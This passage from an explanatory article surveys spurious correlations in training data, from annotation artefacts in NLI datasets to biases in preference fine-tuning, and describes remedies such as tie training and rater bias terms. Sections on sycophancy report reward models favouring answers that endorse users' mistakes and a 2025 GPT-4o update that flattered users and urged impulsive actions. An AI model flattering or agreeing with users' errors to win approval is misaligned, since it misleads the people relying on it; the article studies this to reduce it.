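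The test also doesn't show whether a model that sees both sentences takes the shortcut, so Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that this model relied on artefacts, although the easy examples may also have been simpler in other ways. But 72.7% is far above chance, so the model must have used the premise too.

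Researchers still use hypothesis-only models as a diagnostic. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), Román Jaimes found that ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, scored 89.4% on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. He argues that developers should compare their models with the hypothesis-only score instead of with chance.

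### Word overlap and the HANS test

A test that hides the premise cannot detect some artefacts, because the cue lies in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. Workers had apparently written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise.

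McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned to predict entailment from word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. For each of three versions of this rule, they counted the MultiNLI training examples that fit it and those that contradicted it. Each version is a special case of the one before, so the first count includes the second, and the second includes the third.

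| Predict entailment if the hypothesis is | Agree | Disagree | A pair on which the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the premise | 2,158 | 261 | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | 1,274 | 72 | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

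Exceptions make up about 11% of the cases where the first rule applies and about 5% for each of the other two. The 261 exceptions to the first rule are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model could handle those cases by keeping the overlap rule and learning a second shortcut for negation.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, to test whether models use these rules. The rules give the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. The team tested four models, including BERT, after training them on MultiNLI. All four were almost always right where the rules worked, but where the rules failed, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, with chance at 50%. Online workers found the sentences fairly hard but scored about the same on both halves (75%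 and 77%), so difficulty alone can't explain why the models' errors fell mostly on one half.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. Most of the models now did very well on HANS, which suggests that they could have learned the intended rule from the start if the data had required it. But the improvement did not always generalize. When the researchers left passive sentences whose hypothesis did follow out of the added examples, BERT got every one of them wrong. It had probably learned another shortcut from the remaining examples, that passives never lead to entailment.

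HANS also makes the problem look larger than it is on ordinary text. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) compared HANS with MultiNLI's own examples of high word overlap without entailment. BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on the MultiNLI examples. RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, scored 56.2% and 93.6%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as sentences that begin with "probably", so some of the models' errors on it come from unfamiliar grammar.

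### Recognising individual annotators

Many workers shared the habits described so far, but each worker also has a personal style. This matters because a few people often write most of a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

When each example included a code for the annotator who wrote it, fine-tuned BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. Accuracy also rose slightly on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

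A model doesn't need a code identifying the annotator if it can recognise the annotator from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the five most productive annotators in each dataset and measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 for MultiNLI, where 380 people had shared the work more evenly.

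The most serious result is that accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by 12 to 23 points when the test questions came from people who had written none of the training questions. The other two datasets gave mixed results. Some of the drops could mean only that certain people write harder questions, so Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific annotator's questions from the test set into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on both multiple-choice datasets, which would not have happened if the questions were simply hard, but barely changed on MultiNLI. They recommend that different people write the training and test sets.

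A controlled experiment confirms that a model can use style as a cue. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite Yelp reviews in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. Five-star reviews were always in Shakespeare's style, one-star reviews were always in Hemingway's, and the ratings in between had a mixture. BERT fine-tuned on these reviews predicted the rating correctly 60.4% of the time when this pairing held and 33.3% when it was reversed. Real annotators' styles differ much less than Shakespeare's and Hemingway's, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

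### Patterns that begin in the instructions

Some of these patterns start with the instructions, though dataset makers often blame the annotators. The SNLI guidelines gave workers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and offered "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment. "Outdoors" and "animal" later turned out to be among the words most typical of that label. The example of a neutral sentence added "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses became typical of neutral hypotheses.

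*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets, mostly for question answering. The instructions given to workers contained about eight examples on average. The most common word pattern in each dataset's instructions covered 73% of the examples on average, and the same patterns appeared in about 61% of the data that workers wrote. In one dataset's section on event duration, every example question began with "how long", and so did 88% of the questions workers wrote, although "for how much time" would have worked just as well.

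Parmar and colleagues tested whether "how long" is simply the natural way to ask. For two datasets, they compared questions that workers wrote with and without sample questions, and the dominant pattern was much less frequent without samples.

Most of these patterns cause trouble by narrowing the task, not by pointing to a particular answer as the word "nobody" does. When the researchers trained the T5 model only on questions that fit the pattern, it did worse on questions that did not. On the six datasets where they tested two sizes of T5, the average gap was about 9 points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger. Training on the full data reduced the gaps considerably.

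Hiring more annotators reduces the effect of personal habits, since one person's favourite word tends to offset another's. Habits that come from the instructions remain, because every annotator reads the same instructions.

### When language models write the data

A dataset written by one language model resembles one written by a single annotator. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received, along with a third of the SNLI training premises. When they fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone, it scored 72% on the human-written data and between 86% and 96% on the model-written data.

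The model-written examples were far more repetitive than the workers'. The training data GPT-4 wrote contained the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and Mistral's contained "sitting on a bench" about as often. Roughly a third of GPT-4's 44,500 or so contradictions included the word "swimming". A classifier that used only ten words labeled more than 60% of the model-written examples correctly, but on the human-written ones it did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

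The labels were mostly correct, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. In a sample of 300 pairs per dataset, the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. Some of the words that gave away the label came from the instructions, as they had with human workers. Llama's neutral sentences overused "someone" and "catch", which both appear in the prompt's example.

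Mixing data from several models may help less than hoped. A BERT classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, higher than on new human-written ones, so GPT-4 shares some of the workers' habits. Classifiers trained on one model's text also did well on text from the other models. The models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left their output unfiltered, so a careful developer today could do better.

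In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, found that the student picks up the teacher's sentence structure. To identify the teacher, their method, SCOUT, replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five, such as article, adjective, noun. These counts form a profile of each possible teacher. SCOUT then measures how close the student's answers are to each profile and corrects for how close other models' answers usually are.

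Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that various groups had made by further training two small students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Ten of the twelve were made without any more R1 answers. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, on both maths and conversation prompts, and did not attribute the two original, undistilled models to R1. The right teacher was always among the candidates, which makes the task easier. Even so, the result shows that fine-tuning passes on grammatical habits that nobody set out to teach, and that these habits can persist through later training.

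*The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports a similar transfer of wording. It compared models fine-tuned on templated answers that expressed liking for an animal, expressed dislike for it or merely mentioned it. The models picked up the template's tone as well as the animal's name. Words such as "unpleasant" and "avoid" became more common in the outputs of the "dislike" models regardless of the animal, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 in Qwen models and 1.3 to 1.5 in Llama models.

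A teacher model's style, like any quirk of a data source, becomes a cue only if it correlates with a particular behaviour, for example when developers use one model to write refusals and another to write maths answers.

### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

"Nobody" is an easy case, because few people would defend a rule that it signals contradiction. It is less obvious what to think of "amazing" in a positive review. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that this correlation is spurious too, and so is every other correlation between a single word and a label in a language-understanding task. Their argument runs as follows:

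1. The meaning of a text comes from how its parts combine. Negation or sarcasm can reverse the effect of "amazing", and competent readers know this.
2. A test of understanding should therefore require the reader to combine the parts. No word on its own should make one label more likely than another.
3. If a word does predict the label, the reason is something other than the rules of language, such as the annotators' habits or how often reviewers use the word.
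4. A model that relies on the word has learned about those habits or frequencies, and not about how words form meaning.

The second step matters most, and it depends on what the developers want. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort real reviews accurately. Their conclusion applies when the goal is to build or test a system that understands how people express opinions. By the definition used so far, the same correlation is legitimate for the first goal but spurious for the second.

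They also model how biased writing creates such correlations. Imagine a task with two labels in which a word is equally common under both. Writers reject a fraction r of the examples that pair the word with label 0, and write something else instead. For every 100 examples of the word with label 1, there remain 100 × (1 − r) with label 0, so

P(label 1 | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, 67% of the examples containing the word have label 1, and with r = 0.9, 91% do. The formula does not depend on dataset size, so collecting more data in the same way only makes the correlation easier to detect.

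To detect it, they compare the observed share p̂ of a label among a word's n occurrences with the share p₀ expected by chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

SNLI has three labels, so p₀, the share of a word's examples expected to have a given label by chance, is 1/3. With a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, the test flags a word only if its z-score exceeds about 5. A word that occurs 100 times reaches that threshold if 57% of its examples have the same label, and one that occurs 10,000 times reaches it at 36%. "Nobody is" has a z-score of about 60. The test flagged a very large number of words, including "for", "to" and "there".

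Models respond to these weaker correlations as well. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words that the test linked strongly to that label than for words with the weakest link. One-word inputs are unnatural, so this is only a rough measure of how the model treats the words in real sentences.

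### Informativeness and invariance

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that the argument conflates two properties. A word is informative if seeing it changes the probability of the label. The label is invariant to the word if replacing the word would not change the label. Eisenstein argues that the correlations to worry about are those where a word is informative but the label is invariant to it.

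In a dataset of short reviews like "The pizza was delicious", the word "pizza" predicts a positive label if the reviewers mostly like pizza and dislike sushi. A model should not rely on that word, because swapping "pizza" for "sushi" does not change the opinion in the sentence. "Delicious" also predicts a positive label. Gardner and colleagues' criterion treats the two words alike, even though replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" does change the opinion.

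Eisenstein also shows how rarely real language could meet that criterion. Suppose half the reviews are positive. Of the positive ones, 90% have the form "was good" and 10% "wasn't bad". Of the negative ones, 70% have the form "was bad" and 30% "wasn't good". Then:

P(positive | "good") = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

P(negative | "wasn't") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

Both words are informative even though no annotator did anything unusual. For both to be uninformative, people would have to use "wasn't" in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. Even then, removing "wasn't" from any sentence would reverse its meaning, so a word can be uninformative on average and still decide the label in every case.

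This is a good objection to treating every correlation as a fault in the data, but it doesn't refute the claim that a model which has learned only single-word correlations has not understood the text. Eisenstein's alternative requires someone who knows the task well enough to say which replacements should leave the label unchanged.

### Negation as a test case

Gardner and colleagues' criterion classifies the link between "not" and contradiction in inference data as spurious. That seems right for SNLI, since *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) observes that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. However, the criterion would also classify the correlation between "wasn't" and the label in the pizza reviews as spurious, even though it arises from ordinary usage.

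The invariance criterion has the opposite weakness. Removing "not" from a hypothesis usually changes the correct label, so the criterion gives no reason to object even to the exaggerated correlation in SNLI. Eisenstein acknowledges that neither criterion can single out negation, because both treat "wasn't" and "delicious" the same way.

Joshi and colleagues classify words by whether they are necessary or sufficient for a label. A word is necessary if replacing it would change the label, and sufficient if adding it to an example would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is neither, so a model should ignore it. Negation is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so a model should use it together with the rest of the sentence. A model that has learned the "nobody" shortcut wrongly treats a necessary word as a sufficient one.

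The distinction affects how developers test and repair a model. To test for reliance on a director's name, they can swap in another name and check that the prediction stays the same. Changing a negation should often change the prediction, so testing for reliance on negation requires examples that all contain it but have different labels. Joshi and colleagues also found that erasing a feature from a model's internal representation worked when the feature was irrelevant but substantially reduced accuracy when it was necessary. For "nobody is", a better remedy is to add the missing minority examples. Román Jaimes did this by keeping the hypothesis and having a language model rewrite the premise until the label changed.

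## Preferences of annotators

Raters who compare answers for preference fine-tuning can introduce spurious correlations into the data even though they don't write the answers. If they tend to prefer answers that are longer, formatted as lists or flattering to the user, these features predict the label. A model can then learn to produce them instead of better answers.

### How choices become a score

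Developers usually convert choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r, and the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that raters pick A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher and 88% if it is 2 higher. A reward model learns the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters pick A with probability p, the difference in scores that fits their choices is ln(p / (1 − p)), known as the log-odds.

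Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer, and raters pick the longer one 55% of the time. The reward model fits this by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20. If raters picked an answer 55% of the time because it was slightly better, the gap would also be 0.20, since the formula has no term for the rater's reason.

Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(kr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The strength k is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the starting model wrote the long and the short answer equally often, the lead of 0.20 has these effects:

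| Optimisation strength k | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

At k = 1 the model reproduces the raters' slight preference for the longer answer, and at k = 20 it almost never writes the short one. In theory, DPO leads to the same result, although it has no separate reward model. Its loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score with a measure of how much training has raised the answer's probability.

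Adding raters doesn't correct a preference they share. If three raters judge each pair and each picks the longer answer 55% of the time, the majority picks it 57% of the time, so voting slightly strengthens the pattern. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, but they have no data on this yet.

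### How optimisation amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward increases it. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and set A = 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and A = 0 for one that corrects it. If p is the share of endorsing answers from the starting model, then for small k:

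change in p ≈ k × Cov(A, r) = k × p(1 − p) × (mean reward for endorsing − mean reward for correcting)

The covariance is calculated over the answers that the starting model would write. Sycophancy rises if answers that endorse the belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it, and falls if they have a lower one. For example, if the starting model endorses the belief 30% of the time and the endorsing answers score 0.5 higher on average, then k = 1 raises the endorsement rate by about 10 percentage points.

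The exact formula replaces r with e^(kr), which matters when optimisation is strong. In the example, k = 4 would raise the share to 76% if all endorsing answers had one score and all correcting answers another. When scores vary within each kind, a few endorsing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the lower average for endorsing answers, so strong optimisation can increase sycophancy even where weak optimisation would reduce it. Because of the factor p(1 − p), there is also little sycophancy to amplify in a model that almost always corrects a mistake on its own.

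The difference in average reward comes from pairs in which one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, this difference has the same sign as the raters' average log-odds of choosing endorsement on those pairs. This average can differ from a simple count of wins because it gives a lot of weight to rare, near-unanimous objections. Suppose endorsement wins 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time on the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. Raters then choose endorsement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

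Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

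They then tested the prediction with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest reward. Larger values of N raised sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and lowered it on the others, so the theory predicts the direction of change well. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain as an estimate for everyday use, because the researchers instructed the model to endorse or correct, and it may answer differently without those instructions. The figure also means that the reward favoured correction on most prompts.

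Raters may favour answers that endorse a user's misconception, either because endorsement seems kinder or because they share the misconception. If raters often share it, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of judgment, since the user who wrote the prompt rates the reply. OpenAI added a reward signal based on these ratings when training an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

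By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

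OpenAI's later statement explains the cause more fully. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, so the episode is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' account but doesn't prove it.

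OpenAI's checks before release also failed. Its behaviour tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were positive.

Asking users whether they like the answers is a poor way to test a model that has learned to please users. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems, even when the metrics are good.

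### Length, lists and flattery in reward models

Length was the first of these cues to attract much study. In 2023 Saito and colleagues described a bias towards verbose answers, and Shen and colleagues proposed a way to reduce it in training. In 2024 Singhal and colleagues found that length correlated with the preferred answer in public preference datasets. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference fine-tuning has repeatedly produced long-winded models, both with a separate reward model and with DPO.

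A reward model whose scores correlate with length may not be using length, because longer answers may also be better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one respect, by having a language model rewrite an answer to make it longer, turn it into a list, add jargon, add flattery or make it vaguer. Because any rewriting also changes other things, they then had the model rewrite the result to remove the added feature, and compared the two rewritten versions.

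Four reward models scored pairs of responses to 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair. The models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the padded version higher in 60.1%. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges 39.4% of the time.

A model's strong preference is evidence of a shortcut only when it differs from what people want. The reward models' 89.5% preference for lists is the least serious of the five faults, despite its size, because people also liked the lists. Models and people disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The worst results were for jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed more than half the time.

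Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how well the difference in a feature between two answers predicted which one was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so people mildly disliked the features that the model fairly strongly rewarded.

The training data for these reward models is part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, the original raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The reward models had learned to reward the jargon itself, although in the original data it often came with other qualities, such as expertise. People judged jargon more harshly when the rewriting isolated it from those qualities.

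AI judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better answer, had similar faults. They picked the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore make sycophancy worse.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took existing training pairs, added a feature such as jargon to the rejected answer, and trained the models to keep scoring it lower. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The gain came mostly from two features:

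| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List format | +4.7 |

Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery. The reward models had not favoured these features more than people did, so the training made them favour these features too little. With only 100 questions per feature, changes of three to five points could also be due to chance, but the improvements for vagueness and jargon are too large for that.

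### When training gives a cue weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed how DPO comes to rely on a cue. They assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, some of which determine its quality while others only accompany it. For each pair they subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's. Let μ be the average of these differences and Σ the matrix of their average products. As long as score differences stay small, training settles on weights w that satisfy

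Σw = 2μ

With one quality feature and one cue, both scaled so that their average squared difference is 1, the weight on the cue is

w_cue = 2(μ_cue − ρ × μ_quality) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the average product of the two differences. The formula contains two mechanisms. In the first, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, chosen answers have more of the cue on average, so μ_cue is above zero. This gives the cue weight from the first step of training. The other is correlation leakage, in which the cue varies together with quality and some of the weight that belongs to quality ends up on the cue. They prove that if either is present, the weight on the cue is generally not zero.

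An important exception occurs when the two terms cancel. If chosen answers lead by 0.3 on quality and ρ is 0.5, this predicts a lead of 0.15 on the cue. When the actual lead on the cue is 0.15, the cue gets no weight. At 0.20 its weight is about 0.13, and at 0.10 it is about −0.13, so the model penalises the cue.

The terms cancel when raters judge only quality and make the kind of random errors that Bradley–Terry assumes. An ideal learner with unlimited data from such raters would give length no weight, even if length correlated with quality. With errors of this kind, length would get weight only if raters preferred longer answers for their length. If raters always picked the better answer, the assumption would fail, and length could get weight even though every label was correct. The analysis also assumes that the model can already recognise quality, which real models have to learn.

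A weight on the cue causes errors only if the cue's link with quality changes after training. When it does, part of the resulting loss in performance comes from having a limited sample and shrinks as the dataset grows. The rest comes from the weight itself, and more data of the same kind doesn't change it. Moya and colleagues confirmed this with a small neural network that they tested on pairs in which the cue pointed to the worse answer. Its accuracy was about 25% with both 2,000 and 128,000 training pairs.

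### Tie training

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in features that shouldn't matter, such as length. One answer in each pair is labeled "better" at random, and training otherwise continues as usual.

It may seem odd that random labels teach anything. Suppose the model scores the longer answer in a tie higher by m. Over many ties, each label appears equally often, so the average loss is proportional to

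ln(1 + e^−m) + ln(1 + e^m)

which is lowest at m = 0. If m is 1, a label that favours the longer answer raises the lead with a force of 0.27, and a label that favours the shorter one lowers it with a force of 0.73. The lead therefore shrinks until it reaches zero. Since both answers are equally good, the weight on quality does not affect m, and ties leave it alone.

In the simplest version of the theory, if the cue's variance is five times as high in ties as in ordinary pairs, making 10% of the data ties cuts the weight on the cue to at most 64% of its former size, and making 25% ties cuts it to at most 38%. In the neural network, with enough data, 25% ties raised accuracy on the reversed test from about 25% to about 70%.

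The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better. Details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby did not, but in training they had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the work, gives results for two kinds of ties:

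| Training data | Cues as in training | Cues unrelated to value | Cues reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the cues | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in the cues | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models with ties had more training data, but both kinds of ties added the same amount, so the amount of data can't explain the difference between 77% and 87%. The experiment is good evidence that the method works when its conditions hold. But it used a small model and fictional hotels, and Moya and colleagues built the cues and knew the true value of every hotel. They have not yet tested the method on real preferences for length or flattery.

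Ties would be easy to collect. Developers could let raters mark two answers as equally good, and according to the blog post, some companies seem to do this already and then discard the ties. The main advantage of ties is that nobody has to identify the cue, because if the tied answers differ in a feature nobody has thought of, training still reduces that feature's weight. When a developer can use only a limited number of ties, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects the ones that most influence the model's reliance on the cue.

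Someone must still decide that two answers are equally good. If raters like length, they may rate a long, slightly worse answer equal to a short, slightly better one, and training on that tie preserves their preference for length. The blog post acknowledges this limit. Ties can reduce a model's reliance on features that impress hasty raters, but only to the extent that more careful raters can recognize that those features don't make an answer better.

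### Bias terms for individual annotators

Another approach is to estimate the raters' bias and keep it out of the score. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each rater i:

P(rater i picks A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + b_i(c_A − c_B))

Here c is 1 if an answer has the cue and 0 otherwise, and b_i is how much rater i favours the cue. In the earlier example, b_i = 0.20 would account for the 55% of choices that went to the longer answer, even if the two answers had equal scores. Developers fit the bias terms and the language model together, then discard the bias terms.

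Ferrara and colleagues tested this on data with a known bias. They signed each answer with a first name that American readers tend to associate with a gender and a race, and simulated 60 raters who on average favoured certain names. A model that had signed with women's names half the time did so 96% of the time after ordinary DPO. The bias terms removed 81% to 95% of such shifts, depending on the model and the type of name.

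One term shared by all raters worked almost as well as 60 separate ones, because the language model gets no information about who judged each pair and can only reproduce the raters' average preferences. The separate terms accurately recovered each simulated rater's bias, which could help a developer find unusual raters.

They also used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 real raters. Raters picked the longer answer about 73% of the time when it was at least one and a half times as long as the other. Ordinary DPO lengthened a small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, and the bias terms removed about half of that increase. Raters favoured formatting such as headings and bullet points just as strongly, but DPO barely changed how often the models used it. How strongly raters favour a cue is therefore a poor predictor of how much the model will adopt it.

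The raters' votes show how their biases differ, but Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes cannot show how large the biases are overall. If one rater picks the longer of two answers 55% of the time and another picks it 70% of the time, the second favours length more, by 0.65 in log-odds. Both may be biased towards length, or the longer answer may be better and the first rater biased against it. Collecting more votes does not help, because every split between quality and shared bias fits them equally well.

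By default, the method assumes there is no reason to change how often the model uses the cue. This assumption is reasonable for a signature, but it is a guess for length because longer answers are sometimes better.

### When length is a real preference

People usually prefer a thorough explanation with evidence to a vague short one, and some users ask for a long answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing length bias but ends by questioning whether human preferences are independent of length at all. Lamparth and colleagues point out more generally that many different reward functions can explain the same choices, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one, however large the dataset.

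The way out is to collect pairs in which length and content come apart. The invented figures below show how often raters and two reward models might favour the longer answer:

| What the longer answer adds | Raters | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| Only padding | 40% | 42% | 70% |
| Relevant facts, though the user asked for one sentence | 20% | 23% | 69% |

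If most long answers in the training data add relevant facts, length predicts the label, and both models score equally well on an ordinary test. The last two rows show that the first model rewards information when people haven't asked for brevity, while the second has learned a shortcut and rewards length itself.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school maths problems for a test of this kind, because a correct solution stays correct when padded. A language model wrote short correct answers, incorrect answers, and padded correct answers that averaged 477 words. The test checks whether length alone can make a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one. It sensibly doesn't require the model to ignore length altogether, but maths problems can't show how much detail people want in an explanation or a letter. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee)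 also generates pairs that separate content from verbosity, but uses them for training.

Even with such pairs, the developers must decide whether to satisfy the raters' preference for length. Raters may really prefer padding that adds nothing, perhaps because it looks like effort. By the definition used so far, length is a cue if the developers want the model to respond to content, and part of the task if they only want to please the raters.

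Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections for length bias made reward models less accurate because they treated all of the preference for length as bias and ignored its legitimate influence. Correcting for length can also strengthen another bias.

The MultiPref experiment provides a second example. Ferrara and colleagues compared their method with R-DPO, which subtracts a fixed penalty for length. They measured how accurately each trained model predicted raters' choices on new pairs, and compared pairs that differed greatly in length with pairs that did not:

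| Method (small model) | Share of DPO's extra length removed | Accuracy on pairs that differ in length, minus accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0% | +13 points |
| Bias terms | 45% to 51% | 0 to +2 points |
| R-DPO | 77% | −4 points |

R-DPO was the most successful when judged by length alone, but it became worse at predicting raters' preferences on exactly the pairs where length differed. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that it had reversed the length bias. At the published penalty strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half their length before preference training.

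A zero in the last column doesn't prove success either, since raters' choices might really be easier to predict when one answer is much more detailed, but it is still a better target than a short answer. A developer who corrects for length should check accuracy separately on pairs where people chose the longer answer and those where they chose the shorter one, because overcorrecting will raise accuracy when the shorter answer was chosen and lower it when the longer one was.

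## Traces of scraping and data collection

A collection cue is a trace of where or how someone obtained a training example, such as a watermark, a file format or a website's markup. It creates a spurious correlation when examples with different labels come from different sources or collection methods. Suppose a developer who wants to detect fake product reviews scrapes genuine ones from a shop's website and has a language model write the fakes. The scraped reviews may contain leftover page code that the generated ones lack. A model can then separate the two classes by looking for page code, even though every label is correct and no annotator was biased.

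Target leakage is a related fault in which the input contains the answer, or something that exists only because someone already knew the answer. For example, a table for predicting yearly salary might include monthly salary. Developers can distinguish leakage from a trace of data collection by asking whether the information will exist when the model makes a real prediction. A diagnosis included with an X-ray is leakage because new X-rays won't come with one, while a hospital's mark is a collection trace because new X-rays will also carry some hospital's mark.

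Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) mention in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the chest tube that doctors inserted as treatment. A model that learned to detect the tube could miss collapsed lungs in new emergency department patients, who don't have a tube yet.

### Clever Hans and the horse photographs

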